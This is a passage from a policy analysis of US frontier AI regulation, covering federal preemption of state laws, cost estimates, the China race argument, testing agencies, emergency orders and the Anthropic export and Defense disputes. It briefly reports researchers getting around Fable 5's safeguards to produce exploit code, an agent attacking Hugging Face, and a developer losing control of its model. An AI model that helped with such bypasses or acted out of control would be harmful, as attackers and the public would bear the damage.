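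On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy", which try out different laws so that Congress can copy the ones that work. Congress has already begun to do so. California first required disclosure, Illinois added audits, and a federal draft of June 2026 contained both requirements. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that the draft appears to draw on the frontier laws of those two states and New York.

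States can test rules on using AI better than rules on developing it. If Utah restricts chatbots in schools and Nevada does not, researchers can compare pupils in the two states. They cannot make the same comparison for a law on frontier developers, because the same few companies offer the same models in both states. Congress can still learn from such state laws whether their definitions are workable and what companies put in their incident reports.

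A catastrophe could also spread beyond the state that failed to prevent it. Fiefia accepts this, and told the panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He and Schruers therefore disagree less about who should ultimately regulate frontier developers than about what states may do until Congress acts. Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

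### Attempts to block state laws

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation as part of a tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The advocacy group Public Citizen had counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

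Hung (2026) calls the vote a clear rejection of a federal moratorium, but finds that pressure to centralise authority has persisted. The moratorium would have blocked state regulation without replacing it with federal safety duties, so its defeat does not show that senators would reject preemption in a federal law that included such duties.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some money from states with AI laws the department considered "onerous". The money comes from a $42.5 billion broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

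Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order can still put pressure on states. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

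The administration also opposed HB 286, a Utah bill that Fiefia had written. It would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained on more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan. On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

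HB 286 had much the same thresholds and reporting deadline as California's SB 53. A company that already complied with SB 53 would have had to report to another office and perhaps write a child protection plan, but it would have faced few conflicting duties. The administration therefore seems to have objected to states regulating developers at all, not only to inconsistency between state laws. Fiefia has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to reintroduce the bill.

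### Ceilings and floors

A federal law with ceiling preemption displaces state laws on the same subject even if they are stricter, while one with floor preemption displaces only weaker state laws. If a federal law required developers to report incidents within 15 days, a ceiling would cancel New York's 72-hour deadline. A floor would leave that deadline in force and override only deadlines longer than 15 days.

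The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, was closer to a ceiling on state regulation. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three frontier laws.

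In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge other state laws in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, calls three years "a lifetime in AI". The Institute for Law & AI preferred to fix the draft, partly because the federal government otherwise has to rely on powers that Congress never designed for frontier AI and that give affected companies no due process. A freeze in exchange for binding federal duties is better for the public than the 2025 moratorium. But the draft's transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, so Congress would have had to act again to keep them.

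The frontier safety rules from that draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, set rules for their own agencies' use of AI, and enforce laws that do not single out AI developers.

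This was narrower than the June draft, but it had no expiry date. It also covered far more companies than the bill's federal duties, which applied to developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9 protected anyone who built, trained or owned an AI model. A developer whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations would have had no federal duties under the bill, and no state could have made it publish a safety plan.

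The wording left other questions for the courts. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, the clause targeted the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. But Section 9 does not define "new", so California could have argued that duties already in force were not new. A state might also have kept the power to ban the release of models above a certain level of danger, as long as it did not require outside certification. Such a ban would burden a developer much more than the reports that Section 9 ruled out.

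On 19 November 2026, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that turns the ceiling into a floor.

| Federal proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws specific to AI | Ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "New" duties on developers in three areas | No expiry date |
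| FRONTIER Act summary, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Depends on the full text |

Under the revision, judges may have to decide which of two laws is more protective. New York requires incident reports sooner than California does, but unlike Illinois, it does not require an audit. A court that compared each duty separately could keep New York's deadline and apply a federal audit requirement as well, while one that compared whole statutes might strike down the deadline because the federal law was stronger overall.

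A federal minimum standard would not give companies the single set of rules they want, because any state could still go further. Butler argues that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own. That would work only as long as the federal law kept up with the technology.

Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Supporters of a ceiling also need votes from both parties, as Jung (2026) wrote of the June draft in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Some Republicans are opposed, including Representative Chip Roy, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so more state laws seem likely whatever Congress does.

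### The $600 billion estimate

The most prominent figure for the cost of differing state laws comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). It claims that the federal government would gain about $600 billion from preemption between 2026 and 2035, with $39 billion from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from higher tax revenue.

To estimate the savings on contracts, CCIA starts with the $1.3 trillion that the government is likely to spend on professional services over the decade. It cites its own finding that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, and assumes that preemption would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain in productivity, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. CCIA offers no evidence for the 20%. It also assumes that contractors would pass on the whole gain to the government.

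The tax figure has a more serious problem, because it credits preemption with everything AI is forecast to add to the economy. CCIA takes a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. This adds up to about $3.2 trillion of extra output over ten years. The government usually collects 17.3% of output in taxes, so CCIA arrives at $561 billion. Crediting all of this to preemption implies that AI would add nothing if states kept their laws. The forecast appeared in September 2025, two months after the Senate had rejected preemption.

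CCIA's own assumption about adoption would give a much smaller number. If preemption increased adoption by 20% and the benefits of AI rose in proportion, preemption would account for one-sixth of the gain, or about $94 billion in taxes. Adding the contracts would bring the saving to about $133 billion, which still depends on the unsupported 20%.

Six months earlier, CCIA had estimated the saving at up to $269 billion in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). The saving on contracts was larger then, at $65 billion, because CCIA assumed that AI made workers 25% more productive. The other $204 billion was tax revenue, based on a different forecast of AI's effect on growth. The total later more than doubled because CCIA changed its inputs, not because anyone had measured the cost of a state law.

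Neither estimate has much to do with frontier developers. CCIA's count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 comes from a list last updated on 10 July of that year, so it omits California's SB 53, signed in September, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December. CCIA's examples are consultants and other contractors whose staff use AI in several states, and they would be affected mostly by rules on how AI is used. The number of laws is also a poor measure of conflict between them, because a ban on deepfakes in one state does not make it harder to obey an insurance rule in another.

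In making the US Chamber of Commerce's case against a patchwork of state laws, Crenshaw cites a projection that Colorado's AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. That law dealt with discrimination by algorithms rather than frontier AI development, and Colorado replaced it before it took effect.

### How far the frontier laws conflict

Two laws conflict in the strict sense if a company cannot obey both. Schruers gave an example from online safety, where some laws require a website to check users' ages and others restrict the personal data it would need to do so. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not conflict this clearly. A developer that reports every covered incident within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger, meets the deadlines in all three states. It can also write one safety framework that includes everything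 each state requires. Illinois requires an audit as well, but this does not prevent the developer from obeying the other two laws.

Differences between the state laws still cost developers money. The statutes word their definitions of risks and incidents differently, so lawyers have to check each event against each law, and a developer may have to explain the same incident to several offices during an emergency. If every state passed a similar law and each cost $1 million a year to follow, the total would be $50 million. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is therefore strongest for developers just large enough to be covered.

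States could avoid much of this cost by accepting one another's forms and audits. Their laws would be more likely to conflict if they started setting technical standards. For example, one state might require a developer to keep detailed records of users' conversations to detect misuse, while another required it to delete them. A single federal standard would then be worth much more to companies than it would be now.

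### The argument about China

Supporters of preemption often connect state laws with foreign competition. In January 2026 a coalition led by the conservative group Americans for Prosperity told Congress that fragmented regulation threatened national security (*AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*). OpenAI had warned the government in 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The argument has four steps:

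- American rules slow American developers.
- Chinese developers are close enough to overtake them.
- China would not slow its own developers in return.
- The world is safer, or at least the US is, if an American company stays ahead.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects this reasoning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that gaining an extra month of speed helps national security more than any reduction in risk from oversight would. He argues that leads in AI do not last, that good rules need not slow innovation, and, most convincingly, that racing without safeguards makes every country less secure.

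### How much a rule would cost the lead

No study has measured how much a frontier law slows American developers, and the effect will depend on the law. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of China and Chinese developers keep their current pace. A law that made the Americans 5% slower would reduce their lead by about five weeks after two years, while one that halved their pace would eliminate it in 16 months. Requiring a month of testing before release need not slow development, because a company could keep training its next model while it waited. Competition from China is therefore a serious objection to strict limits on development but a weak one to a disclosure law.

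Even these figures may exaggerate the loss. Chinese developers learn from American models and published research, so they would probably make slower progress if American developers slowed down. Some rules also protect the US lead. Requiring developers to secure their model weights makes it harder for foreign governments to steal them, and a theft could shrink the lead more than years of paperwork would.

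Estimates of the American lead over China vary with the measurement. Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but the figures come from a 2025 report and do not translate directly into time. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by several months, but that lag excludes unreleased systems in both countries. The AI Futures Project gives a longer estimate, that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped.

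Abiri concludes from the short lead that sacrificing safety for speed makes little sense. But a short lead is also easier to lose, and an official who thinks a few months could decide a military contest would conclude the opposite. A government cannot determine how much to sacrifice for the lead from its length alone.

Computing power may affect the lead more than any frontier law passed so far. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. If each chip sustained a thousand trillion operations a second, together they could reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about 32 hours. No single company would have received all the chips, and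 none of them had shipped by May. Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China.

Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, a loophole the Commerce Department addressed with an interim rule on 16 November. Members of both parties want to go further and permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The government opposes a state reporting law for fear of losing its lead to China, but approving chip exports on this scale is a greater threat to that lead.

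### Whether China regulates too

China regulates its AI developers. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a 2025 opinion piece on the New York State Senate's website, argues that China has far more national AI regulation than the US and has been catching up anyway. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that could restrict the release of its most capable models abroad.

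China's experience is evidence that a country can regulate AI and still make rapid progress, though Chinese developers might have caught up faster with fewer rules. It is weaker evidence that China would match an American slowdown, because a rule about exports does not limit how fast a company trains its next model. People who argue that restraint would be mutual need evidence that China limits dangerous capabilities, and the number of Chinese regulations does not provide it.

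### What a lead is worth

A lead can improve safety if the leading country uses it to repair software before attackers have equally capable models, as Mozilla did with Mythos, or to slow down. American developers would need roughly a year's lead to accept the year's delay in Gan's racing model without falling behind. A government that refuses every delay to keep its lead gives up the safety that a delay could provide.

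A lead also does little against some of the dangers Abiri describes. If a developer loses control of its model, people are harmed no matter where the developer is based. If many countries can soon build a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, building such a model first offers little protection.

The case for racing China to build a decisive AI system depends on how much worse it would be if China built one first. Suppose caution gives the US a 70% chance of being first, with a 10% chance that its system ends in disaster. Racing raises the chance of being first to 80% but the chance of disaster to 15%. If a Chinese victory would end in disaster 25% of the time, the total risk is 14.5% with caution and 17% with racing, so caution is better. Racing is better only if a Chinese victory would end in disaster more than half the time. "Disaster" here has to include political outcomes,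 such as permanent domination by an authoritarian state, as well as accidents. These numbers are invented, but anyone who uses China as a reason to avoid safety rules is making a similar judgement.

### Talks between the US and China

If the US and China slowed down together, neither would have to give up its position. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping, the US announced that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

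An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For several days Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have spent that time wondering whether the US government had ordered the attack.

The channel would not slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that rival firms may restrain each other if the danger is high enough and progress is visible. Governments face a similar problem. Each would need to know how capable the other's unreleased models were, which are the models companies and armies most want to keep secret. Inspectors could more easily count chips and monitor data centres' power use, but that would not reveal a better algorithm or computing power rented in a third country.

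## Whether governments can oversee developers competently and fairly

Officials who can inspect or stop frontier developers might make honest mistakes, because they know less about the models than the companies do. They might also use their power to punish a critic or help a favoured firm. Better tests and more staff reduce mistakes but do little to prevent abuse. Preventing abuse requires legal limits on what officials can order, and judges who can overrule those orders.

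### What the testing agencies can do

CAISI, the US body that tests frontier models, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the American Action Forum. By June 2026 it had agreements to test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CSIS reports. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a model's release. In 2026 it tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and, with the UK's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3's hacking ability. The British institute has no legal power over developers either, although it does not need permission to test an open-weight model.

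The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. It is part of the European Commission, which can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall one under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. But these powers took effect only in August 2026, so the office has had little time to use them.

The June 2026 House draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) argues that computing would not be the main expense, because testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one. Experts are scarce, and frontier companies also want them and can pay them more. Secure facilities for classified work are expensive too.

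If CAISI spent $60 million of the $100 million on staff who cost $500,000 each, it could employ 120 people. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would give the agency at least five jobs: evaluating models, setting standards, certifying private assessors, coordinating with other agencies and governments, and measuring how far AI is automating its own development. That leaves about 24 people for each job. Many of the staff would have to come from the companies they test, and might hope to return. Khan therefore wants rules that keep employees away from cases involving a former employer and delay their return to industry.

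Officials also need time to define what they are measuring. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later the government had still not settled which incidents count. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks looks optimistic, because the same official would also have to write the IVO licensing rules in that time.

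Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be quicker to set up than a new private industry of assessors, and more independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also proposes that the government do this work first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private market develops.

### A testing deadline that the agency can miss

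OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release. The evaluation would be compulsory, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty.

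Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI has three teams, each of which needs the full 30 days to test a model. If developers submit three models in a month, CAISI can test them all. If they submit five, two go on sale untested. The rule is therefore weaker when the agency is busy, which gives a developer with a doubtful model an incentive to submit it in a crowded month. Cutting CAISI's budget would also weaken the rule, without any change in the law.

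Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension when it misses a deadline, instead of letting the developer go ahead automatically. That would solve the problem of one crowded month, but if five models arrived every month, the backlog would grow by two a month and the extension would soon run out too. If no model could be released until the agency had finished, developers and their customers would have to wait because there were too few testers. Charging developers fees may be a better remedy. The FDA met its deadlines for new drugs after Congress let it charge the industry fees, and frontier developers could easily afford a few more testing teams.

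Under OpenAI's proposal, a test would not stop a release even if it were completed on time. Khan thinks disclosure and later liability can work for most risks but are weak for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo one. The proposal does avoid making one government office the censor of new models, and Khan accepts that aim as legitimate.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Even a well-staffed agency would make mistakes. Suppose 1 model in 50 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test catches 18 of them and misses two. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe models. About 84% of the 116 flagged models are therefore safe, because safe models are so much more common.

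An agency that tested 20 models a year would flag two or three, and in most years all the flagged models would be safe. Developers would complain, mostly with good reason, and politicians might loosen the test shortly before a dangerous model arrived.

A second test can reduce either kind of error, but it increases the other. If the agency runs another test of the same quality and stops only models that fail both, it stops about 10 safe models instead of 98, but catches only 16 of the 20 dangerous ones. If it stops every model that fails either test, it catches nearly all the dangerous ones but stops 186 safe ones. These figures assume that the tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests use similar questions, they will probably misjudge the same models.

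The length of an order matters as much as the accuracy of the test. Suppose that holding back a model costs $50 million a week and releasing a dangerous one causes $2 billion of damage on average. Banning all 116 flagged models for six months would prevent $36 billion of damage, but the bans on safe models would cost $127 billion. The agency could instead hold the flagged models for a week, test them again, and ban only those that failed twice. Delays to safe models would then cost about $18 billion, and the agency would prevent about $32 billion of damage. Officials can therefore reasonably act on weak evidence if their orders are short and easy to reverse.

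This works only if a hold does the developer little harm and can be reversed. A large company can wait a week, but a start-up about to launch its only product might lose its investors. And a hold comes too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### The June export directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

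On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic said the government had not given it specific details of the security concern.

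On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to certain trusted partners, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls. Fable's customers had been without access for almost three weeks.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what was essentially a false alarm. The company found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, although it says CAISI tested its safeguards and agreed they were very strong. The comparison needed only models that were already available, so a well-staffed agency could probably have made it within days.

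The government may still have been right to act before it was sure. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a more serious bypass could have made Mythos's hacking abilities available to the public. Officials also reversed the order once they had examined the evidence.

Export law was poorly suited to this risk, however, because it distinguishes between users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a German hospital lost access. An order to block the risky kind of request would have targeted the danger better. Anthropic eventually blocked such requests with a new filter, which it says stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, so some of the disruption from the order continued after it ended.

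The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or code, was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators doubted it already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

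DW reported that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to several conditions. Anthropic says its commitments include earlier government access to new models and significant computing power for government research. Many people would welcome these promises, and some built on earlier cooperation. But a company whose best products are off the market cannot easily refuse, and officials who can obtain promises this way have less need to ask Congress for a law.

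### The dispute with the Department of Defense

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Most of the facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, are undisputed. The department had given Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

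On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and compelled it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

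Two courts have reached opposite results on the designations. On 27 August the California court found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a hearing beforehand, and exceeded its powers under the law. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivery. The court accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers but issued a permanent injunction against the broader measures.

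On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in this case covers "any person". The appeals court therefore did not require hostile intent. The government had shown that Claude once refused requests at another agency, and it feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court found that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had challenged the ruling,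 but for now the department can exclude its products from defence contracts.

The courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements. Outsiders can reasonably disagree about how much the designation was punishment and how much it was hard bargaining over a purchase. Neither court was reviewing a safety rule, but the case shows that officials can use a broadly worded security power against an American company that resists them, which is what opponents of emergency powers over AI fear.

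Procedural safeguards gave companies less protection than they seemed to. Both laws required steps that the department had skipped. The California court held that this mattered, while the appeals court called it a harmless error. Legislators who want a procedure to protect companies should therefore specify what happens to an order when officials skip that procedure.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

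Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026, the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the procedure:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing.
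2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to share all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that states the facts and reasons.
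4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding each time.

Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the danger had passed, and could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

These protections are stronger than those Anthropic had in June, but they leave a large gap because no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire instead, a judge might never consider whether it had been justified. The June directive lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could have ended without a court ruling. The Secretary could also choose the official who ran the hearing.

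The bill makes an exception for constitutional claims, but it describes these as challenges to the emergency power itself or to the Secretary's authority. The exception may not cover a company that accepts the law but claims that one order was retaliation. A developer that defied the order while waiting would risk fines of up to $10 million a day, and its managers could go to prison for up to 10 years.

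Another clause makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and an order that bypassed it would be unenforceable. That would discourage improvised restrictions, but officials could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason. The June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, and the Defense Department cited the security of its supply chain.

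### A judge first, or an order first

Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would require a judge's approval before any order to halt an AI model took effect. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order and show a near-term catastrophic risk, defined much as in existing US laws on frontier AI. The draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model.

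This design protects against abuse better than the other two, and it would suit a company with Anthropic's recent history. Its weakness is the delay between an official's first suspicion and the judge's decision. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay might be short when the evidence is clear. But evidence of an unfamiliar danger is often unclear at first, and a careful judge might refuse an order that a week of testing would have justified.

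The SAFE AI Act would include "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. In their announcement of 19 November, the sponsors promise due process but do not mention time limits, the burden of proof or court review. If the bill's embedded evaluators were competent, officials would have better evidence before they acted, and would less often stop safe models or fail to stop dangerous ones.

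| Design | Who can stop a model | When a court can intervene | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | No government body | In lawsuits after harm | Letting a dangerous model through |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Before the order | Letting a dangerous model through when early evidence is weak |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce | After a final order | Stopping a safe model for up to 45 days |
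| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal officials | Not stated in the announcement | Probably stopping a safe model, unless the final text adds strict limits |

Legislators could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary act at once but ending the order after seven days unless a judge extended it. In the invented example, a week's hold followed by a second test was worthwhile, whereas a long ban based on one test was not. The seven-day limit would also reduce the damage an official could do to a critic. The judge would need advice from experts who had not worked on the first test, because a court that relied on the agency's results would tend to repeat its mistakes.
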